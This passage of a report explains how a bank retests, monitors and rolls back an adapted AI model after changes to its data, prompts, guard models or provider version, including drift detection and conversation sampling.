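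Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital. One system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms afterwards. The first system's vendor releases an update, covered by its change plan, that improves accuracy for elderly patients. The alarms may now work less well, even though nobody has changed them, because their settings were based on the old estimates. Neither vendor can easily detect this, so the hospital has to test the two systems together. The bank likewise has to test its assistant together with the filters and tools that other firms supply for it.

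### What to retest

Because safety scores for the original model do not carry over to an adapted one, each change calls for new tests. The bank can match them to what has changed:

| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| New training data or adapter | Task accuracy, harmful and harmless requests, differences between groups, extraction of personal data, activation probes |
| New documents or search settings | Whether the search finds the right passage and respects permissions, and whether answers cite it correctly |
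| New system prompt | Requests involving several rules, topic limits and false refusals |
| New guard model or threshold | Missed harm and false alarms on the bank's own messages |
| New model from the provider | All of these, and every action the assistant can take |

A provider's update needs the widest testing because the bank may not know what the provider changed. If the bank runs the model itself, it also has to retrain its LoRA adapters, since each one adjusts a particular set of weights. A bank that rents a hosted model should ask for a fixed version and for notice before the provider withdraws it. It can also send the model the same few hundred requests every day, with the same settings, to detect unannounced changes.

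The bank should compare the old and new versions request by request, because they can fail the same number of tests but on different requests. If each version fails 20 of 1,000 tests and only five of those failures are the same, the new version has introduced 15 others, one of which might be sending money without an identity check.

Testing for differences between groups may require data about characteristics such as ethnicity, which EU law strictly protects. According to Orrick, the July amendments widened the legal basis for using such data to find and correct bias. The use must be strictly necessary, and the bank must first consider synthetic or less sensitive data. The amendments do not require anyone to test for bias.

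### Monitoring after release

Tests before release cover situations the bank thought of, and those situations change. Afdideh and colleagues distinguish two kinds of drift. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answers do not, as when a new advertisement brings in many questions from students. In concept drift, the right answer to the same question changes, as when a new law gives customers longer to dispute a payment. The bank can detect the increase in student questions by tracking what people ask about, but someone has to check answers against the current rules to catch outdated advice.

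Reading a random sample of conversations is useful but will miss rare failures. If the assistant makes a serious mistake in one of every 2,000 conversations, it will make about 50 in a month with 100,000 conversations. The chance that staff find at least one by reading 500 at random is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{2000}\right)^{500} \approx 0.22$$

Staff should therefore also read conversations that led to a complaint, a reversed payment, a guard's warning or a handover to an employee. They still need the random sample, because those signals reveal only failures that someone or something has already noticed.

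Before releasing a version, the bank should decide which results would make it withdraw that version, such as a single disclosure of another customer's data or a doubling of false refusals. It can then return to the previous adapter quickly if the rest of the application still works with it. Switching back is also a change, so the bank needs to record it and briefly test the previous adapter with the current documents and tools.
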